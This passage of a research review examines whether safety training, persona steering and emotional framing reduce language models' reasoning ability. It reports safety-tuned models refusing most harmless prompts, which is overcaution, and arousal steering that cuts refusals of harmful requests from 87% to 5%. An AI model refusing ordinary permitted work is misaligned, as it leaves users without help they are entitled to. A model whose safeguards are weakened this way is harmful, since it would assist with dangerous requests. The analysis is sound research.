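The examples were just as short and formulaic as before, so poor data don't always cause a large loss. A large loss also requires training that is free to change the weights widely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman predict, from a simple linear model, that a low-rank update spares abilities spread over many directions, as they suppose reasoning is. They found no such benefit from adapters when they trained a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, although *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that adapters do preserve performance in instruction-tuned models.

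Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on DirectRefusal with rank-32 adapters. Their results are even harder to reconcile with entanglement, because the models became extremely cautious.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before | After | Reasoning, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% | 61.6% | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 74.5% | 74.3% |

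After safety training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but its reasoning score fell by less than one point. Only the smallest model lost a noticeable amount of reasoning ability, and it had also become the most likely to refuse.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, protect reasoning one training step at a time. Let gₛ be the gradient of the safety loss and gᵣ the gradient of the loss on reasoning problems. A small step of size ε against gₛ changes the reasoning loss by about −ε gₛ·gᵣ. If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, gₛ·gᵣ is negative and reasoning gets worse. In that case the method removes the conflicting part:

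g̃ₛ = gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) gᵣ

For example, let gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−0.6, 0.8). An ordinary safety step would raise the reasoning loss by 0.6ε. A step using the corrected gradient, (0, 0.8), still improves safety but, to a first approximation, doesn't affect reasoning. Chen and colleagues' method for reducing over-refusal, described in the previous section, uses the same kind of projection.

Sun and colleagues trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. On five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.9% to 47.4%, the 7-billion model's fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion model's rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. However, the 7-billion model lost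 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

The projection accounts for a modest part of this. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The training also included reasoning problems, which may have offset some of the damage from the safety training.

This 7-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning average barely changed, was also heavily over-cautious. Its safety scores match those of the version that Sun and colleagues trained without harmless prompts, which refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three test sets, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%.

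### What remains when safety is equal

These results suggest that the safety tax comes mainly from the training data and the training method. Full fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal examples lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 39 points, or by 9 after the examples were rewritten. Training two Qwen3 models on the same examples with adapters lowered their scores by less than 1 point. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ. But all of these models became much more likely to refuse, and if refusing inherently reduced capability, the loss shouldn't vary so widely.

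The best case for entanglement is the 15.5 points that s1.1-7B still lost on rewritten R1-ACT data. But the rewriting didn't remove every mismatch. Each new version follows the content and order of someone else's reasoning, and the failed rewrites stay in their original form. Xie and colleagues also combined rewritten DirectRefusal examples with an adapter. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average went from 57.8% to 59.2%. With both remedies in place, they found no residue at all. (The same adapter settings with the original examples left the model as unsafe as before, so they can't show how much the rewriting contributed.)

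The losses in very small models may be real, since Qwen3-0.6B got worse under every method that Fu's and Lee's groups tried. A small model may have less room to store any new behaviour, cautious or not, without disturbing an old one.

These experiments all concern refusal of harmful or harmful-looking requests. As with conditional steering, a model can learn to refuse such requests without changing how it approaches an algebra problem. None of the experiments trained a general disposition to self-doubt.

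### The comparison with positive data

Training a model to reason can also weaken its safety. The rate of harmful answers from s1.1 rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after it was trained on worked problems that contained nothing hostile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disrupts models' safety by fine-tuning them on 5,000 harmless instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset, then uses 50 safety examples to recover it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies the curvature idea from section 1 to this kind of damage. In its analysis, how much alignment a model loses depends on how sharply its safe behaviour changes along the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

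In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues find a related effect without any training. Switching on the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, though the difference at 8 billion was not quite statistically significant. But reasoning and safety don't always conflict. Of the 32 open models tested in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), the three safest were all reasoning models.

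Latif and colleagues then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong mathematical reasoning. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores their responses for safety and helpfulness, and moves the model's weights towards those of the better copies. A second term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The training used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. It also included a safety instruction, which the researchers removed for the final test.

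| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Restored, with the pull towards the start | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Restored, without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The restored model got one fewer problem right. The model trained with GRPO got ten fewer right and was not measurably safer, another case of lost reasoning without added caution. GRPO used 1,000 prompts and a different training budget, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is better. The successful restoration also tests the hypothesis only weakly, because it lowered unsafe responses by only 5.5 points in a single training run.

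These studies lack a positive counterpart to DirectRefusal. One could pair 1,000 ordinary requests with a fixed thought such as "I'd love to help with this!" and a short, cheerful reply, then fine-tune all the weights for five passes. The cheerful replies would need to be as short as the refusals and as unlikely under the original model. If the MATH500 score fell by 40 points again, caution would not explain the loss. If it fell by only 10, refusal itself would account for some of the lost capability, and repeating both runs with rewritten examples would show whether the difference remains when the wording is familiar to the model.

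## Personality traits pushed to both ends, and suspicion

Psychologists describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Researchers can push a model to both ends of each trait and compare how much capability it loses at each end. The safety-training experiments didn't allow this comparison because they had no positive counterpart to refusal.

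### Ten poles on six benchmarks

The most direct comparison is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They changed individual neurons, the small units inside each layer that are active on some text and inactive on other text. For every neuron, they measured how much more often it is active on text that is high in a trait than on text that is low in it:

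δ = P(active, high trait) − P(active, low trait)

A neuron that is active on 70% of outgoing answers and 40% of reserved ones has a δ of 0.3. Neurons with a large enough difference in either direction count as trait neurons. To make a model more outgoing, the researchers add α times a reference activation to the trait neurons that are more active on outgoing answers and suppress those that are more active on reserved ones. To make it more reserved, they do the reverse.

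They applied this to eight models. Four are from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were IFEval, BBH, GSM8K, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with more answer options) and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Each model answered the same questions with and without steering and always picked its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain any difference.

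The table gives accuracy at the high pole minus accuracy at the low pole, averaged over models and benchmarks. The last column shows how often individual comparisons had the same sign as that average.

| Trait | High minus low, in points | Same sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 88.1% |
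| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 57.1% |

On all five traits, models scored lower at the pole that most people would consider less desirable. This fits the hypothesis that negative dispositions reduce capability more than positive ones, but the order of the traits does not fit it well. The gaps were largest for closed and withdrawn characters, who are neither especially cautious nor hostile. Models did better at the high pole of conscientiousness, the trait closest to carefulness. Anxiety, the most obviously negative of the five dispositions, made the least difference, and the direction of its effect was only slightly more consistent than chance.

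A small gap means only that an anxious model did about as badly as a calm one, not that anxiety is harmless. On BBH, all ten conditions lowered the average accuracy of the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5 points. On the instruction-following test IFEval, all ten raised accuracy by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

The effects on reasoning also depended on model size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the changes on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, they were close to noise, though IFEval scores still changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more robust reasoning. Alternatively, the same strength may have moved the traits less in the larger model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

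### What the gaps might be measuring

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that their method changes personality, but they did not measure how far each trait moved in their own experiment. The number of trait neurons can differ between traits and between the two poles of one trait, so the pushes may have been unequal. The gaps of 11 points for openness and 2 for neuroticism could therefore mean that closed-mindedness is especially harmful to capability, or that the researchers pushed openness harder.

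The IFEval results suggest that much of the effect has nothing to do with personality. Making a model outgoing and making it withdrawn both raised its score by more than 10 points, so the cause is probably something the two interventions share. IFEval checks mechanical requirements, such as the format of an answer, and steering may have changed the format in a way that raised the score. The unsteered models averaged only 42%, which left plenty of room for such a gain. At most, about 4 of the 11 to 15 points depend on which trait was steered.

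The same reasoning applies to BBH, where every condition lowered scores. The four unsteered models averaged 61.8%, so a loss of 39.5 points leaves a withdrawn model at about 22%. A fall that large looks more like a breakdown than a moderate effect of being reserved. The study has no control that changes an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the loss comes from the trait.

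GPQA scores, however, had little room to fall. Guessing gives 25% on its four-option questions, and the unsteered models scored between 22.8% and 31.5%. GPQA is therefore a poor measure of lost ability, yet it is one of the six benchmarks in each average. The averages may also leave out a model, since the percentages in the last column of the table correspond to 42 comparisons, and eight models on six benchmarks would give 48.

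Chen and colleagues also tried choosing a personality for each question. For a new question, their method finds the most similar question in a reference set and recommends every personality with which Llama 3 8B answered that reference question correctly. This reached 78.7% on MuSR, compared with 54.1% for the best single setting. But a new question counts as correct if any recommended personality gets it right, and several attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess. The best single setting for Llama on MuSR, BBH and GSM8K was no steering.

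In 14 of 19 comparisons, the gaps had the direction that Chen and colleagues expected from human psychology, in which openness goes with higher intelligence test scores and anxiety interferes with working memory. This resemblance doesn't require a shared mechanism. A model trained on a lot of text about incurious people may portray one by giving the kind of answers such a person would give, including wrong ones.

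### Prompting and steering the same traits

If a trait itself reduced reasoning ability, the reduction should be similar however one induces the trait. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, tested this with the high end of each trait. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with example answers, and separately steered it with unit-length directions, using the strength and layer that worked best for each trait. The table shows the gain in the trait on a scale from 0 to 1 and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

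| Trait | Gain, prompted | MMLU, prompted | Steering strength | Gain, steered | MMLU, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.91 | −6 | 200 | 0.64 | −14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | −7 | 100 | 0.44 | −45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | −8 | 200 | 0.50 | −25 |
| Openness | 0.24 | −7 | 110 | 0.10 | −3 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | −7 | 250 | 0.29 | −43 |

Steering reduces capability most for agreeableness and conscientiousness, both desirable traits. Even a model that started at 65% would score below chance after a 45-point drop, so the Gemma model steered toward agreeableness had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

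One pair of traits favours the hypothesis. Handa and colleagues steered extraversion and neuroticism at the same layer and strength. Steering towards neuroticism lowered accuracy by 11 points more than steering towards extraversion, although neuroticism rose less than extraversion did. With 350 questions, that difference is probably too large to be chance. But this is one pair in one small model, and MMLU accuracy barely differed between the two traits when the researchers used prompts instead of steering.

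In Llama 3 8B, prompting raised neuroticism by 0.99 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, while a fine-tuned adapter raised neuroticism by 1.00 and lowered accuracy by one point. A model can therefore write as if it were thoroughly anxious and still answer the questions about as accurately. The larger losses under steering must come at least partly from steering itself.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a direction for each personality trait from 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait examples. They then added or subtracted it at equal strength to steer models towards either end of the trait. They limited the strength so that a judge model would still rate the writing at least 3.5 out of 5 for fluency. They tested three models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

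The table shows the average change in accuracy from the unsteered model, in percentage points, for the five desirable poles (high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low neuroticism) and the five undesirable ones.

| Model | Test | Desirable poles | Undesirable poles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ministral 8B | MMLU | −3.6 | −0.4 |
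| Ministral 8B | ARC | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC | −3.0 | −2.2 |

In five of the six rows, the desirable ends of the traits lowered scores more than the undesirable ends. The differences are small, and the tests had few questions. One question was worth about half a point on Llama's MMLU test, and every ARC score is a whole percentage, which fits a sample of about 100 questions better than the 500 the paper describes. These results can't establish that kindness makes a model less accurate, but they make it unlikely that negative traits pushed this hard cause a large, general drop in accuracy.

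The strength was also sufficient to change the models' behaviour. Llama's agreeableness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.2 to 1.3 at one pole and rose only to 4.5 at the other. The headroom explanation in section 2 implies that the disagreeable pole should reduce capability more, but it caused no loss on either test.

Headroom also doesn't explain the order of the traits in Chen's results. In Bhandari and colleagues' ratings, unsteered Llama 3 8B scores 2.7 for extraversion, which is closer to withdrawn than to outgoing. It scores 1.6 for neuroticism, so its default character is far from anxious. If this distance were the main cause, anxiety should have produced a large gap in Chen's experiment, and withdrawal a small one or none.

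Unlike accuracy, fluency fell more with steering towards the undesirable poles. Across five models, the judge's fluency rating dropped by an average of 0.6 out of 5 for the undesirable poles and 0.1 for the desirable ones. Fluency was worst at the careless pole. When asked how it would approach an essay for a test, a Llama model steered towards carelessness ended with "My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!" This is poor writing but also a fair portrayal of a careless student, and a judge may have trouble separating the two. The ratings may also not measure fluency alone, because the fluency prompt printed in the paper asks the judge how strongly the answer reflects the trait.

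In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) compared two ways of steering the same trait in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Adding an ordinary averaged direction for neuroticism cut the share of valid answers on a personality questionnaire from 95.9% to 14.1%, and the model repeatedly said it felt stuck. Subtracting the same direction, which should make the model calmer, left only 28.3% of answers valid. Because both adding and subtracting the direction made most answers invalid, most of the collapse must come from the direction itself or its strength rather than from anxiety.

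When Zhang and colleagues instead used a single sparse autoencoder feature for neuroticism, 96.1% of the answers stayed valid and the trait score still doubled, from 0.21 to 0.44. The model steered toward neuroticism did worse on several parts of a social-skills test. Its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 36.2% on information processing and from 47.1% to 41.9% on decision-making, while its creative skill score rose from 63.3% to 72.4%. The model steered toward calm matched or beat the unsteered model on information processing and decision-making. These results are better evidence that anxiety reduces capability than the collapse is, although steering toward neuroticism moved the trait twice as far as steering toward calm did.

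### Answer length

A withdrawn model may lose accuracy because it writes less and so skips steps in its working. This would explain why extraversion matters a lot in Chen and colleagues' results but little in Bhandari and colleagues' tests, where the model only has to choose among options. It also fits Ong and colleagues' finding that a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for most of the variation in the side effects of steering.

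Openness may have a large gap for the same reason. Bhandari and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the directions for openness and extraversion, the highest for any two of the five traits. In their examples, Llama gave short answers when steered towards the low end of either trait. It answered a question about choosing between friends and a book in two short sentences when steered towards low extraversion. Low openness made it equally brief about painting, though the unsteered model had talked at length about watercolours and digital art.

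Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, propose this explanation explicitly. They made 11 variants of Llama 3 8B by training it further on different kinds of text, such as legal documents, classic literature and technical forums. They then compared each variant's scores on a personality questionnaire with its accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Extraversion correlated only weakly with accuracy on MMLU, at about 0.13. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.43 for science and mathematics and 0.48 for social science. They suggest that "machine extraversion" stands in for wordiness, which leads a model to reason in steps.

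They did not measure answer length. The correlations also depend on one model, the original Llama before any further training, which had both the highest extraversion score and the highest accuracy in these two subject groups. Without it, the correlations fall to about −0.06 and 0.11. A simpler reading is that further training on narrow text made every variant somewhat worse and also happened to lower its extraversion score. All the scores lay between 2.9 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the variants barely differed in personality.

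Wang and colleagues also describe a "suppression advantage", in which a model with weak social traits reasons better on hard problems. Their main example is a variant trained on programming forums and code, which scored low on both extraversion and agreeableness and did comparatively well on MMLU-Pro. But this variant scored below the original Llama in all seven subject groups, and another variant with the same extraversion score did worse than most in science and mathematics. These results give little reason to think that suppressing personality improves reasoning.

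Answer length therefore remains a plausible explanation, but it hasn't been tested directly. Researchers could start by recording the number of tokens in each answer, then ask the withdrawn model to write out its working in full. If its BBH score recovered, the trait would have changed how much the model wrote without removing its ability to reason.

### Are personality and reasoning separate?

Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, argues that personality and reasoning occupy different parts of a model's activation space. If that were true in general, pushing any trait should reduce the model's capability only slightly.

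Wang trained the last four of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B, together with two small added networks, to recognise fictional characters from samples of their speech and to predict their Big Five scores. On 1,000 new samples, the mean squared error was 0.0113, which means a typical error of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores used as the correct answers came from another language model. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain information about personality, but it doesn't show that reasoning uses different activations.

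The paper's other evidence has the same limitation. A two-dimensional plot of 1,000 character samples arranges them roughly by openness. Wang also searched over layers and steering strengths, and found that steering at layers 14 to 16 could make the model villainous while keeping it coherent. The paper reports no scores on MMLU, GSM8K or any other test of reasoning, although its abstract mentions preserved intelligence.

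Wang also built some of the separation into the training. One term of the loss penalises overlap between the readouts for the five traits:

L = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W holds one direction for each trait, and the penalty is zero when all five directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Separate trait directions are therefore expected after this training. The penalty also applies only between traits, so all five directions could be perpendicular to each other and still overlap with those the model uses for arithmetic.

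Without such a penalty, whether the trait directions overlap depends on how researchers find them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fitted them to trait scores by linear regression in Llama 3.3 70B and found them roughly perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues subtracted average activations and found considerable overlap. Their neuroticism direction pointed partly away from those of the other four traits, with cosine similarities between −0.41 and −0.55. Steering a model towards anxiety with such a direction also steers it away from openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, so any of these changes might cause a loss of accuracy.

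### Suspicion

No Big Five trait is the same as suspicion. Low agreeableness comes closest, because agreeableness includes trust. But agreeableness also includes kindness, modesty and willingness to go along with others, so a disagreeable model may be rude without being suspicious.

Chen and colleagues found that disagreeable models scored 6.5 points below agreeable ones. Other studies find the opposite. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the disagreeable version of each model matched or slightly beat the unsteered model on both MMLU and ARC, and never did worse than the agreeable version. Ministral 8B, for example, scored 73.8% on MMLU when steered to be disagreeable and 67.5% when steered to be agreeable.

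Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two poles is unusually fair because steering one sparse autoencoder feature up or down changed the agreeableness score by almost the same amount, +0.079 and −0.077. The table shows accuracy on parts of the social-skills test, followed by the share of valid answers on the personality questionnaire.

| Measure | Less agreeable | Unsteered | More agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
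| Anger management | 29.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Decision-making | 49.3% | 47.1% | 41.7% |
| Detail management | 53.7% | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| Information processing | 47.2% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Creative skill | 66.7% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Valid answers | 99.4% | 96.0% | 94.2% |

The disagreeable model's score fell sharply on managing anger, where its disposition bears directly on the right answer. On skills that are less social, it held steady or improved slightly, while the agreeable model got worse. The small improvements may be noise, because some of these categories contain only a few dozen questions and Zhang and colleagues printed the results they considered characteristic of each trait.

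The feature is a poor match for suspicion. It responds most strongly to words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", so turning it down probably removes tenderness without adding distrust. In the same study, the score for "capacity for trust" dropped from 61.3% to 46.3% when the researchers turned up neuroticism, which suggests that pushing a model toward anxiety may make it more suspicious than pushing it toward disagreeableness.

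A more direct approach is to steer a model towards a sceptical role. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) did this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They took directions for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from the role library that Lu and colleagues had released. Each direction contrasts the role with the ordinary assistant.

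They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions. Each prompt states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which agrees with it. The measure of sycophancy is

s = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

For comparison, they built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 labelled examples. On average, the three role directions lowered s 68% as much as this targeted direction on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The figures for Skeptic were 81% on Gemma and 92% on Qwen, and those for Judge were 63% and 86%.

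The effect is more convincing on Gemma, where ten random directions of equal strength lowered s by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.71 for Skeptic and 0.56 for Judge. On Qwen, random directions lowered s by 0.76 on average, with wide variation, so disturbing the model in any direction may account for some of the drop for Skeptic (1.82) and Judge (1.70). Judge also changed few of Qwen's actual choices, reducing the share of agreeing answers by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for Skeptic.

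A model that disagrees more might also reject true statements. To check, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". With the Skeptic or Judge direction, the model got all 16 right, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, it got 13 right, and the other three answers were too unclear to grade.

This is weak evidence that scepticism does not reduce capability. A model that makes no errors on 16 questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The questions also tested easy facts, which a model could still recall even if its disposition interfered with multi-step reasoning. An AI reviewer graded the answers from excerpts and knew which direction had produced each one.

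Kelkar and colleagues did not test how the Skeptic and Judge directions affect general ability. They ran no general benchmarks, such as MMLU or TruthfulQA, and list this as a limitation. Even a good result would not settle how suspicion affects ability, because suspicion is doubt about a person's motives rather than their claims. Ong and colleagues' direction for detecting harmful intent is closer to suspicion, but they did not test knowledge or reasoning either.

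## Negative emotion and reasoning

Neuroticism, the Big Five trait closest to negative emotion, covers a broad range of moods. Other researchers have tested single emotions, such as disgust, fear and calm. Some write the emotion into the prompt, so the model reads an upset message. Others steer the model's activations along an emotion direction, so its own responses become more fearful or less calm. Only steering tests a disposition directly, because a model can do worse on an upset user's question without becoming upset in its own replies.

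### Emotion in the question

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 arithmetic and science questions in six emotional tones while keeping the quantities and relationships the same. One question asks how far Elvis is from home after driving west for 5 hours and east for 8 hours at 18 mph. The disgusted version calls the hours "revolting" and the speed "pathetic", but the answer is still 54 miles. A small Qwen model answered the original correctly but gave 234, the total distance driven, for the disgusted version.

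To write the emotional versions, the researchers trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on examples from a larger model. A program checked that the numbers had not changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the meaning, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Eighteen models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, then answered the original and emotional versions. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems.

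| Emotion | GSM8K | MultiArith | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 6.1 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Fear | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Anger | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Surprise | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Joy | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Disgust and fear lowered accuracy the most and joy the least, but anger lowered it only slightly more than surprise did. Joy is also the only clearly positive emotion of the six, so the comparison between positive and negative emotions depends on joy alone.

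Emotion seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. When the researchers turned the emotional versions back into neutral ones, models correctly answered 70% of the questions that the emotional wording had made them miss. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by only about 1 point, in no consistent direction, and archaic or bureaucratic wording didn't lower it. But a version with gross details and no emotional words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so part of the effect of disgust may come from its imagery.

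Dokme and colleagues explain the losses partly as a competition for attention, in which emotional language distracts the model from a key quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 1,866 errors that four small models made on emotional versions and put 30.0% in this category. The share was 4.5% for the original questions and 13.8% for plain paraphrases, so emotional wording roughly doubled it compared with ordinary rewording. The most common kind of error, losing or misreading a condition of the problem, made up about the same share of errors with emotional wording (49.0%) as with paraphrases (50.3%).

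Emotional wording also moved the models' final-layer activations three to four times as far from the original as neutral rewording did. Disgust and fear, the most harmful emotions, moved them furthest, so it is hard to tell whether the harm came from the emotion or from the size of the change. The same difficulty arises with traits that lie far from the default character.

The losses are small in the strongest models. GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.0% to 95.8%, and it stayed at 95.8% when the problems were rewritten to be neutral again. Flaws in the rewriting could explain a gap that small.

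### Good and bad news at different depths

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) asked which layers of a model process good and bad news. Each set of prompts had a positive, a negative and a neutral version. In one set, the writer has been accepted by a PhD programme, has been rejected by it, or has received an email about it. Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral prompt, replacing its activations at one layer with those from an emotional prompt, and repeated this for every layer. The most important layer was the one where the swap most changed the model's preference between replies such as "congratulations" and "sorry".

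In three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, bad news had its strongest effect 14–27% of the way through the network, and good news 53–66% of the way through. Venkatesh compares this with the human tendency to react faster to threats than to rewards. A simpler explanation, which Venkatesh also offers, is that words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise on their own, while good news may take more context to identify.

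The steering results fit the simpler explanation. Steering with a direction taken from the good-news layers reliably made replies to neutral prompts more positive. The direction from the early bad-news layers had a weak effect in the two Qwen models and the reverse effect in Llama. An early layer may detect a negative word without representing anything like a negative mood. The measure of negativity was also imprecise, since most of the words on the negative list, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", are flat rather than negative.

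These experiments included no reasoning tasks, so they don't show whether bad news overlaps with reasoning more than good news does. They do complicate comparisons between emotions, because a layer used to steer both joy and sadness may suit one much better than the other.

### Valence, arousal and refusal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to highly activated. Fear and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and serenity is pleasant and low in arousal.

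Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for these two axes in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They first built a direction for each of 27 emotions, measured against neutral text. They then found the main components along which the 27 directions differ, and asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal. Finally, they looked for the mix of components that best predicted the ratings:

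w = Uβ

The columns of U are the components, β holds their weights, and w is the resulting axis in activation space. The researchers computed one axis for valence and one for arousal, and made them perpendicular.

In Llama, the positions of 27 emotions on the two axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A good fit is easy to get with so few emotions, so a more informative test used 44,728 English words that people had rated, and the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Single words may convey little about arousal, which depends on the situation, but the weak correlation leaves some doubt about what the second axis represents.

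Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement with a different method. They measured how easily a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish each pair of emotions, then treated the results as distances to map the emotions. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

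Moving a model within this plane changes how readily it refuses. When Sun and colleagues lowered arousal in Llama, refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 86%. When they raised it, refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%. These figures come from the highest steering strength, 0.45, where 29% to 71% of outputs were degenerate. At a strength of 0.30, lowering arousal increased the HarmBench refusal rate from 86.5% to 93.5%, while raising arousal reduced it to 59.5%. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

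Arousal affected sycophancy too. On a set of political questions, lowering arousal reduced how often Llama agreed with the user's stated view from 78% to 61%, while raising it increased the rate to 84%. Valence also changed both sycophancy and refusal, but less consistently. On XSTest, making valence more negative raised refusals from 8% to 55%.

Negative emotion and caution overlap only partly. Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and both qualities should make a model more likely to refuse. Anxiety is also unpleasant, but its high arousal should make refusal less likely, so an anxious model might refuse less than a calm one.

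Sun and colleagues think that steering works largely through word choice. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its helpful answers, which often began with "Here". Typical refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, subdued part of the plane, so steering in that direction makes them more likely. To test whether these words matter, the researchers fixed the model's scores for 21 of them at their values for the first word of the reply. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0% even without emotional steering, while doing the same with 21 random words had no effect. An emotion could therefore make a model decline a question by making it more likely to start with "I can't", without changing the model's knowledge.

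MATH500 accuracy stayed within 1% of its usual level at steering strengths up to 0.10, and IFEval scores stayed within 2% up to 0.20. At 0.45, steering toward negative valence made 84–94% of outputs degenerate, far more than steering arousal did. This is some evidence that negative valence is unusually disruptive. The evidence would be stronger with a matching figure for positive valence, and with mathematics scores at strengths where the text still makes sense.

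### Reversing calm

The largest loss of performance from emotional steering comes from removing a pleasant state. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter model that works as an agent on security exercises. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, like η in section 2. Subtracting the "calm" direction at layer 15 with a strength of 0.3 lowered the model's score by 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 9.1 to 13.2), or 71% of the unsteered score. A strength of 0.2 lowered it by 7.1 points.

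Adding negative emotions changed the score far less than subtracting calm did. With a push of 0.2 at layer 21, "desperate" raised the score by 2.0 points, almost the same as the 2.1 points for "calm", although the two directions point partly away from each other. "Vigilant", the closest of these to caution, lowered the score by 1.2 points. All three confidence intervals include zero. Subtracting calm evidently isn't equivalent to adding desperation or vigilance, so the 71% loss can't be used to estimate the effect of either.

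The loss also depended heavily on the layer, since reversing calm did less damage at layer 21. Doubling the steering towards calm from 0.2 to 0.4 at layer 15 lowered the score below its unsteered level. The figure for reversed calm comes from three runs. Steering with a random direction of the same length at layer 15 would show how much of the loss is specific to calm.

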